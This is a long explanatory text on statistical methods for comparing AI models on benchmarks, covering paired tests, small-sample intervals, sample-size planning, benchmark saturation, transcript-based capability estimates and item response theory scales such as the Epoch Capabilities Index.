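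Pairing helps most when combined with averaging over repeated attempts. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the gap to be significant if each is run once and the comparison is unpaired. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Similar models tend to get the same questions wrong, so most of the noise left after pairing is random variation in each model's answers, which averaging reduces.

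For questions marked right or wrong, the usual paired test is McNemar's. It ignores the questions that both models solved or both failed, since these don't help to tell the models apart. Let b be the number that only the leading model solved and c the number that only the other solved. If the models were equally good, each of these b + c questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the exact p-value is

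p = 2 × (probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin)

On a set of 41 problems, scores of 88% and 76% mean that one model solved 36 and the other solved 31. The result of the significance test depends on how many problems both models solved, which the totals don't show.

| Solved only by the leader | Solved only by the other | Exact p-value | Mid-p value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
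| 6 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.227 | 0.146 |

The second row corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The paired standard error gives a p-value of about 0.05 for that row, so the approximation is too optimistic on a set this small. The mid-p value counts only half the probability of the observed result, which makes the test less cautious. Based on simulations, Arawjo (2026) recommends the mid-p value for sets of fewer than 100 questions in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*.

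Very small sets rarely give a significant result. Suppose one model solves nine of ten problems and another solves seven, on a set such as First Proof, which asks for proofs of research-level results. If the first model solved everything the second did and two more, the exact p-value is 2 × (1/2)², or 0.5. If instead the second model solved the one problem the first missed, the problems they disagree on split three to one, and the p-value is 0.625. Neither result is evidence of a difference. However many questions a set has, a model needs a lead of at least six to reach significance on the exact test. When one model wins every problem they disagree on, the p-value is 0.063 with five such problems and 0.031 with six.

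### Intervals for small benchmarks

The ordinary confidence interval assumes that estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using it on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. On smaller sets the interval can extend above 100%, and it has zero width when a model answers every question correctly.

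They recommend the Wilson interval, which moves the estimate towards 50% and never extends outside the possible range. With z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Solved | Ordinary 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 42% to 98% | 40% to 89% |
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 36 of 41 | 78% to 98% | 74% to 95% |

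Bowyer and colleagues also recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that every true score is equally likely and then update that assumption with the results. This approach gives the probability that one model is better, which is often what a reader wants to know. If one model solves nine out of ten problems and another solves seven, the probability that the first is better is about 84%, treating the results as unpaired. That is a reason to prefer the first model if someone has to choose today, but it is weak support for a published ranking.

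Arawjo found that a simpler method by Bonett and Price was more dependable in the worst cases than the Bayesian one for estimating the gap between two models on the same questions. The Bonett and Price method adds one to b, one to c and two to the number of questions, then uses the ordinary paired formula. For the second row of the Tier 4 table above, it gives an interval from −2 to 25 points. Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the results many times. None of the bootstrap intervals reached 95% coverage on paired right-or-wrong data, even with 100 questions.

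None of these intervals allows for errors by an AI judge. In Arawjo's simulations, a judge's biases created significant differences between equally good systems. With marks from 1 to 5, this risk was highest when the judge's agreement with human graders was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually find reassuring. Evaluators can correct the bias with prediction-powered inference, which estimates it from human marks on a random sample of the answers.

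### How many questions a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size if it exists. For a 5% significance level and 80% power in an unpaired comparison, the number of questions per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two models' true scores. To tell 95% from 92%, each model must answer 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0736)/0.03², or roughly 1,050 questions. Halving the gap would require about four times as many.

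If both models answer the same questions and their results have a correlation of 0.5, about 540 questions are enough. FrontierMath has 326 private problems across its four tiers, so a single run on all of them would have less than 80% power to detect this difference. For two models averaging about 85%, an unpaired comparison would reliably detect a gap of about 8 points on Tiers 1 to 3 and about 21 points on Tier 4.

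In one of Miller's examples, reliably detecting a 3-point gap with a paired comparison takes 969 questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. That is hardly possible when each problem takes a specialist days to write. More attempts per question are a partial substitute. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to use this kind of calculation to choose the number of questions, and to run several trials of each.

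### Questions that share a source

The formulas so far count each question as independent evidence. If several questions come from one source, such as a reading passage or a template with different numbers filled in, a model that fails one will often fail the others. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each group of related questions as a unit:

SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of D²)

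For each question, the evaluator subtracts the model's overall score from its result on that question, then adds up these differences within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, calculating the standard error from these group totals made it three times as large as treating the questions as independent.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how reusing templates affects the spread of scores on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark of grade-school problems generated from templates. A small mathematics model's scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

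A standard formula from survey research gives the approximate loss. With m questions per source and a correlation ρ between questions from the same source, the variance increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so the factor for ten problems per template is 7.7, and 100 such problems are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Tasks from the same software project are much less uniform. On SWE-bench Verified, ρ was typically about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects were equivalent to about 26 tasks drawn at random.

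Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are only a few groups. Qiu addresses this by estimating ρ from earlier models' results on the same benchmark, and results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan a typical new evaluation. The same problem affects benchmarks made of altered questions. Humanity's First Exam, for example, has 544 questions but only 136 families of variants, so its effective size is between 136 and 544.

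### Many models compared at once

A leaderboard with ten models has 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce two or three false differences on average. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, a gap then has to be about 3.3 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96.

This correction is stricter than necessary when all the models answer the same questions, because the comparisons overlap. For p-values on sets of at least 30 questions, Arawjo recommends the Romano-Wolf procedure, which uses the correlations between comparisons to set a less strict threshold. Arawjo's software groups models into rank bands and reports those it can't separate as tied, which is more accurate than numbering the models from first to tenth.

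The top score on a leaderboard is also likely to be too high, because the leader is often both good and lucky. Suppose ten models would each solve 80% of all possible questions, and any two models' results on a 41-question benchmark have a correlation of 0.5. On average, the best of the ten will score about seven points above the group's mean by chance. The same bias arises when a developer tries many prompts or settings and reports the best result. Testing the chosen model again on new questions gives a score without this bias.

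## Recognising a benchmark that is too easy or too hard

Two models may have similar scores because they are about equally capable, or because the questions are too easy or too hard to separate them. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it compared six models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in science. All six scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. The scores alone can't show whether the models are nearly equal at science or have differences that only harder questions would reveal.

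### Ceilings, plateaus and floors

Scores bunch together for four main reasons, and each takes different evidence to recognise.

| Condition | Typical scores | Evidence that confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| True ceiling | Top models close together near 100% | An audit finds few faults, and harder questions on the same subject separate the models |
| Ceiling made by faulty questions | Top models close together below 100% | Models agree on answers that the grader rejects, and scores rise after corrections |
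| Plateau below the ceiling | Top models close together below 100% | An audit finds few faults, and the models' wrong answers differ |
| Floor | Nearly all models near zero, or near the guessing rate | Easier questions or more attempts separate the models |

A ceiling caused by faulty questions looks the same as a plateau on a leaderboard, so an evaluator has to read the models' incorrect answers to tell them apart. A new kind of model may suddenly end a plateau, but the ceiling remains until someone corrects the questions.

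If the best models all plateau at 60% on a mathematics benchmark, the questions are worth checking, because the likely causes are faulty questions or a limit that current models share. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the prompt removes. The ceiling is 100% for a fully stated mathematics problem, because the statement determines the answer. It is lower for an ambiguous question, and no model can reliably exceed it without more information. Among the benchmarks Majumdar compared, the mathematics benchmarks with tightly bunched top models all had near-perfect top scores. On Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering benchmarks with more ambiguous questions, the top models bunched together well short of 100%.

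When a model answers nearly every question correctly, its score gives only a lower limit on its ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tries to find the task length, measured by how long people take, at which GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time without writing out its reasoning. The model scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks in the analysis. The central estimate was 7.2 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 13 minutes to no upper limit, because the model failed too rarely to show the limit of its ability.

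Floors cause the opposite error. A score near the floor shows only that the questions were too hard, so it can't support the conclusion that a model lacks the ability to reason. Scientific American drew that conclusion about traditional language models after the best models solved less than 2% of FrontierMath in 2024. A score near the floor can also hide real differences between models. A model with a 5% chance of solving each of 41 problems would solve none of them about 12% of the time, the same score as a model that could never solve any.

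### The saturation index

Evaluators often call a benchmark saturated without saying how they decided. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to its ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, the paper calls it stagnated.

Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. On a benchmark with n questions, the steps are:

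SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues divide it into five bands: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 or more).

Suppose the top five models score 96%, 95%, 94%, 93% and 92%. Only the first and last scores enter the formula.

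| Questions (n) | √n | Standard error of the gap | R | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10.6 points | 0.38 | 0.87 | High |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.3 points | 1.20 | 0.24 | Low |

The ordinary standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate their results. This makes their index a poor substitute for a significance test. With the ordinary formula, the four-point gap on 10,000 questions would be about 12 standard errors, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference.

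The square root also affects what the bands mean. An index of 0.02 corresponds to a gap of 1.96 of these enlarged standard errors, so across most of the "low" band, the top five models count as statistically alike by the study's own criterion. Humanity's Last Exam is in this band, with an 11.4-point gap, an R of 1.23 and an index of 0.22. If all 2,500 of its questions counted in full, R would be about 8.7.

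When Akhtar and colleagues tested the index with n instead of √n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the order of the benchmarks changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks than for declaring a particular one saturated.

The index also doesn't distinguish scores that have reached a benchmark's ceiling from scores that have levelled off below it. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model is always at the "ceiling". LiveBench, which its developers update regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as a sign of stagnation but still count LiveBench among the most saturated benchmarks in their study.

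### Saturation in 60 benchmarks

The study applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, using scores from public leaderboards. Most of the benchmarks came from reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. The index was high or very high for 29 benchmarks, 14 of them in the top band. Scores on some of the 29 have plateaued, as they have on LiveBench, so not all of them had necessarily become too easy.

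The saturation index was high for 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula gives them a lower index for the same scores. Benchmarks with open-ended questions were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

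Akhtar and colleagues expected public benchmarks to saturate faster than private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on. They found no meaningful difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If keeping questions private cut the chance of saturation from 50% to 25%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time. The study also compared benchmarks at a single point in time and did not track how quickly each one saturated.

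In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) attribute saturation both to better models and to the likely presence of test questions in training data. If this contamination were the main cause, private benchmarks should have distinguished between top models for longer than public ones. They did not, which is weak evidence that models would have saturated many of these benchmarks without seeing the questions.

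On a saturated public benchmark, one model may reach 98% by solving the problems and another by remembering some of the answers. Similar scores therefore do not show that contamination is harmless.

GPT-5.4 Pro's results on FrontierMath give no clear sign of contamination. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch AI found that the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the rest. Neither difference was significant, and they point in opposite directions, so OpenAI's access is unlikely to explain most of the model's score.

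### FrontierMath's rise from floor to ceiling

FrontierMath went from a floor to a ceiling in less than two years. The table gives the best scores reported at each date.

| Date | Version | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1 | Under 2% | Did not exist yet |
| December 2024 | 1 | About 25% (o3) | Did not exist yet |
| October 2025 | 1 | 29% (GPT-5) | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| End of 2025 | 1 | 41% | – |
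| First half of 2026 | 1 | 50% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| June 2026 | 2 | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 88% (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | 2 | 94% | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The score for the end of 2025 is from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, which reports a median forecast of 40%. The 94% is from Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), a review of AI forecasts. The 94% presumably refers to Tiers 1 to 3, since GPT-6 Astra's score on Tier 4 was higher.

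Scores rose above the floor within weeks of the launch, although the o3 result came from OpenAI's own test. In 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro was already close to the 57% ceiling set by faulty questions, even though the record of 50% seemed to leave half the benchmark unsolved. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reported at the time that the developers expected saturation in the next year or two.

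The jump between versions therefore overstates the models' progress. On Tiers 1 to 3, the corrections could account for the whole rise from 50% to 87%, since GPT-5.4 Pro may already have solved about 87% of the sound problems. On Tier 4, a rough adjustment for the faulty problems raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to only about 61%. The remaining 27 points of the rise probably include real progress.

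OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" Tier 4. Its launch table gives these scores, which the last column converts into problems on the assumption that they cover the 41 private ones:

| Model | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

These five scores have a low index, 0.18, by Akhtar and colleagues' formula. The index measures how close the top five scores are to one another, whereas OpenAI means that one model has almost reached the maximum. Tier 4 can still distinguish GPT-6 Astra from Claude Opus 5, whose scores are about 3.3 ordinary standard errors apart. But a better model than GPT-6 Astra could solve at most one more problem, and GPT-6 Astra's four-problem lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is too small to be significant in any paired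 test.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond had a similar history in science. When the benchmark appeared in November 2023, GPT-4 had the best score, 38.8%, which was only about 14 points above the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. By late 2025 the top five models scored between 82.9% and 87.7%, according to Akhtar and colleagues. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* called the benchmark "clearly saturated".

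The five best GPQA Diamond scores in OpenAI's September table are 96.0%, 95.3%, 94.6%, 93.7% and 93.7%. With 198 questions, the index is 0.93, up from 0.88 for the late 2025 scores. Akhtar and colleagues list 564 questions for the benchmark, but the 2025 index is high with either number. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5, the lowest of the six models, by about seven questions. On an exact paired test, this lead would be significant only if Claude Fable 5 had solved at most one question that GPT-6 Astra missed.

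A score of 96% on GPQA Diamond also means that the share of faulty questions can't be much above 4%, unless models matched wrong answers in the key through lucky guesses or shared errors. Scores are therefore close to the true ceiling, although an audit of the last few questions could still change the order of the top models.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that the models differ in ways their close scores on GPQA Diamond don't show. In the same launch table, with tools, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, the reverse of their order on GPQA Diamond. If both models answered all 2,500 questions, the gap is more than five standard errors. However, the exam covers more fields than GPQA Diamond and has many faulty questions, so the reversal doesn't prove that Claude Fable 5.1 is better at science.

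### Predicting ability from correct solutions

Two models that answer every question correctly may still solve them differently. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether these differences predict how models will do on harder questions. The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, used transcripts, which are full records of a model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

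The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped the models into six-month periods and tried to predict the ability of each period's models (the targets) from the previous period's models (the references). They counted a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. They used the remaining, harder questions to measure each target's actual ability with item response theory, a method that estimates question difficulty and model ability together.

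The main test had 16 target models, eight from late 2025 and eight from early 2026. All were open-weight, because commercial providers often hide their models' reasoning. The test covered science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The mathematics questions included three years of AIME problems and harder sets such as the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam. In each field, the researchers sampled up to 100 saturated questions and kept only the transcripts that ended in a correct answer, so the predictions could not depend on accuracy.

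The most successful method was pairwise judging:

1. A language model acting as judge reads a question and two correct solutions, and says which one came from the more capable model.
2. The judge repeats the comparison with the solutions in the opposite order, to reduce any bias towards the first or second.
3. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how the judge's preferences relate to differences in ability.
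4. Comparisons between a target and the reference models then place the target on the same scale.

The baseline gave every target the average ability of the reference models. Its mean squared error was 1.37, and pairwise judging reduced this 5.3-fold, to 0.26. Squaring exaggerates the improvement. On the ability scale, the typical error fell by a factor of 2.3, from about 1.2 units to 0.5.

Three cheaper methods had errors between 0.86 and 1.01, and none was significantly better than the baseline across the four fields. One used simple features such as transcript length, another used an embedding (a numerical summary of the text), and the third had a judge rate one transcript at a time.

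Pairwise judging worked best in coding, where it cut the squared error from 2.14 to 0.14, and in cybersecurity, where the error fell from 1.39 to 0.26. In mathematics the error fell from 1.32 to 0.42, but the improvement was not significant under the study's main test. The method was also unreliable over time in mathematics.

| Target models' release period | Squared error in mathematics, baseline | Squared error in mathematics, pairwise judging |
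|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Early 2025 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

In three of the five periods, the judge's comparisons were no more accurate than assuming that the new models were as good as the average old one. The typical error in early 2026 was about 0.75 units. By the study's overall estimates, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, one of the strongest and one of the weakest target models in mathematics that period, were only 0.65 units apart, too close to rank with an error that large. Judging more questions increased the error in early 2026, which suggests that the judge had a consistent bias.

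One of the study's examples shows how such a bias could arise. Two models correctly answered a physics question about the possible energies of a quantum system. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's solution because it contained an explicit derivation, but didn't notice that the derivation gave a sum of squares as 1 instead of 2. A judge that rewards the appearance of rigour will overrate models that write long derivations.

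The worst failure came in early 2025, with the first reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through problems at length before answering. The mathematics judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was an older model without this training, and it underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its mean squared error was 6.20 for these models, compared with 0.24 for the three others. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the judge, the error was still 3.37. This is a serious weakness because evaluators most need a warning when a new kind of model is much more capable than its predecessors.

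The headline result also depends on what counts as saturated. The main test used questions that the three strongest reference models solved, but weaker target models could still fail them. When the researchers kept only questions that every reference and target model had solved, as on a fully saturated benchmark, the squared error of pairwise judging rose from 19% to 49% of the baseline's. The error was 81% of the baseline's in mathematics and slightly higher than the baseline's in science.

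Hidden reasoning is the main practical problem in comparing frontier models. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the squared error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62, with similar increases in cybersecurity and science. Pairwise judging without the reasoning still beat the baseline in coding for all six commercial models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity tasks also predicted ability in mathematics about as well as mathematics transcripts did. Evaluators could therefore look for signs of mathematical ability in longer tasks with tools, where models have more opportunity to behave differently.

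### Remedies for a saturated benchmark

Harder questions are the most direct remedy, because they test abilities that the old questions didn't require. In OpenAI's launch results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. On a new version built from flaws of the previous three months, they scored 39.0% and 5.5%. The gap grew from 21.5 points to 33.5, and the new version leaves room for future models to score higher. Scores may have fallen partly because the models had already been exposed to the older flaws, not because the new version is harder.

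Harder questions are expensive to write and check. Epoch AI thinks reasoning benchmarks can no longer rely on the usual text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take an expert several hours. It proposes giving up at least one of these features, or the requirement that human experts do better than models. Each choice has a drawback. Longer tasks usually mean fewer questions and larger standard errors, and tasks that are hard to grade lead to judging errors. With unsolved problems, as in the 68-question FrontierMath Erdős listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models' scores may cluster near zero instead of near the maximum.

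Stricter scoring can get more information from existing questions. If one model has a 99% chance of solving each question and another has a 97% chance, their scores will usually be about two points apart. On pass^8, which requires success on all eight attempts at a question, the expected scores are 92% and 78%. Stricter scoring helps much less if each model always fails the same few questions, and it doesn't help with faulty questions. Because it measures reliability, it can't show which model would solve a harder problem.

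Cost and time can distinguish models that are equally accurate. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra matches Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding tasks at a lower cost. On a more general index, Astra performs about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer tokens, but it costs more overall because its price per token is 2.5 times as high. Buyers may care about cost, but token use is a better measure for researchers comparing abilities because prices change. Neither cost nor token use shows what a model could do with an unlimited budget.

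Transcript analysis is fairly cheap for evaluators who already have the transcripts. In the *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* experiments, pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each six-month period. In coding and cybersecurity, it beat the baseline with a tenth of the questions, for about $6. Evaluators in those fields could use it for an early estimate while they write a harder benchmark. In mathematics, it is too unreliable to rank frontier models, so evaluators still need harder questions.

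## Putting models on one scale and dividing it into tiers

Percentage scores are hard to compare when two models have taken different tests, or when one test has become too easy for both. Item response theory, which psychologists and educators developed for exams, deals with this by placing models and questions on the same scale. It also lets an evaluator calculate how precisely a given set of questions can measure a given model.

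### Ability, difficulty and information

In the two-parameter version, the probability that a model solves a question is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is the question's discrimination, which controls how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance, and a model three units above it has a 95% chance. The evaluator estimates all these quantities together from a table of which models solved which questions.

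The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the probabilities unchanged, so only differences have meaning.

The information that a question supplies about a model's ability is

a²P(1 − P)

This is largest when P is 50%. It is close to zero when the model is almost certain to succeed or fail, because the evaluator could have predicted the result without asking. If the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is

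SE = 1 / √(total information)

Suppose a test has 50 questions with a = 1, and the model's ability is 3.

| Difficulty of every question | Chance of solving each | Information per question | Total information | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 0.045 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.25 | 12.5 | 0.28 |

It would take about 277 of the easy questions to match the precision of the 50 harder ones. A better model, with an ability of 4, would be expected to lead by one or two questions on the easy test and by almost 12 on the harder one. A test that is too hard is just as imprecise as the easy one, since 50 questions of difficulty 6 would also give a standard error of 0.67.

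An evaluator who wants to know whether models are above or below a boundary should therefore choose questions whose difficulty is close to it. However, the test will then measure models far from the boundary poorly. Spreading the 50 questions evenly between difficulties 0 and 6 instead would raise the standard error at an ability of 3 from 0.28 to 0.36, but lower it at an ability of 0 from 0.67 to 0.49.

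Discrimination (a) involves a similar trade-off. A question with a = 2 gives four times as much information as one with a = 1 about a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty, but only about a fifth as much about a model three units away.

Multiple-choice questions need a third parameter, c, for the chance of guessing correctly. Kearns uses this version:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

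With four options, the chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0.25. For a question whose difficulty matches the model's ability, guessing reduces the information the question gives about that ability from 0.25 to 0.15. An evaluator would need about 83 such questions to get as much information as from 50 equally difficult questions that models can't guess.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

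Epoch AI applies a very similar formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a single scale of general capability built from 41 benchmarks. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope.

Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another.

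For example, suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one each have a slope of 0.1, and model A scores 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, A's capability is 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 20 points more difficult. Models B and C each score 50%, but B was tested only on the easy benchmark and C only on the hard one. C is therefore 20 points more capable than B, even though they have no benchmark in common.

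In this example, an error in one model's score can also distort the comparison between other models. If model A had seen some of the hard questions in training and scored 50% on them, the hard benchmark would appear only 10 points more difficult than the easy one. Model C's lead over B would shrink to 10 points, even though their own scores hadn't changed. In practice, Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks at once, so an error in one score has less effect as long as many models link the same benchmarks. Sparse links are still a problem. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic has an internal version of the index that adds hundreds of mostly private benchmarks. So few results connect these to the public ones that Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

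Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range carry little information. A benchmark's usefulness for comparing top models depends on its slope as well as its difficulty. WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (an earlier puzzle benchmark in the same series as ARC-AGI-3) have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes. The last two rows below apply the formula to models as capable as today's leaders.

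| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98% |
| 166 | 84% | 99% |

ARC-AGI was much better at distinguishing models around 145, but WeirdML is now better at distinguishing the leaders.

The index uses average scores because results on individual questions aren't available for many benchmarks. As a result, Ho and colleagues point out, splitting one benchmark into two halves would double its weight without adding any data. They also think the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them yet. Faults in the underlying scores also affect the index, including wrong answer keys, contamination and differences between harnesses. Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively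 to benchmarks. If so, the index would understate how far those models are behind the leaders.

### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also has a record mathematics score of 170, but its software engineering score of 164 is below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

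To calculate a domain score, Epoch AI keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the model's capability from its results in that domain alone. A mathematics score of 170 therefore means that GPT-6 Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these scores can't show whether mathematics or software ability is improving faster, because the method scales both to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. A domain score may also be based on as few as two benchmarks.

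GPT-6 Astra's two-point overall lead over Claude Fable 5.1 is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In Epoch AI's table of earlier models, Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5 with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard error of about 2 points. If GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have similar and independent errors, the lead is about 0.7 times the standard error of the difference, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that Claude Fable 5.1 is more capable. The true uncertainty about the gap is probably somewhat smaller, because each interval describes a model's distance from the two anchor models, and the leading models share some of the error in that distance.

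The three-point difference in software isn't much larger, but it fits an older pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software benchmarks than their general ECI would predict, and worse on mathematics. The mathematics gap had nearly closed by May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general ECI.

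GPT-6 Astra's mathematics score of 170 warrants some caution because the model is close to the ceiling of FrontierMath Tier 4. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, solving 39 of 41 problems instead of 40 would lower the capability implied by the result by 3.6 points. Epoch AI's fitting method gives little weight to a benchmark near its ceiling, where the curve is flat, so the 170 must depend mainly on mathematics benchmarks that the model has not saturated.

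### Is there one ability or several?

The general index assumes that a single number can sum up what a model can do. If so, models that do well on one benchmark should also do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that predictions from the single number explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

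Statisticians use factor analysis to look for the hidden quantities, or factors, that could produce such correlations. Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac looked at the scores of 591 open models for separate abilities like those in theories of human intelligence. They found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance and a smaller one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge, but could not fit a statistical model with the separate abilities they were looking for.

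To show that mathematics is a separate ability, an evaluator needs evidence that mathematics benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another than with benchmarks in other fields. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. If MATH scores predicted results on a history quiz as well as they predicted FrontierMath scores, there would be no reason to treat mathematical ability as separate. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones, but reverses the two figures in its notes on method. If the first version is right, the categories measure partly different things, but the difference is modest.

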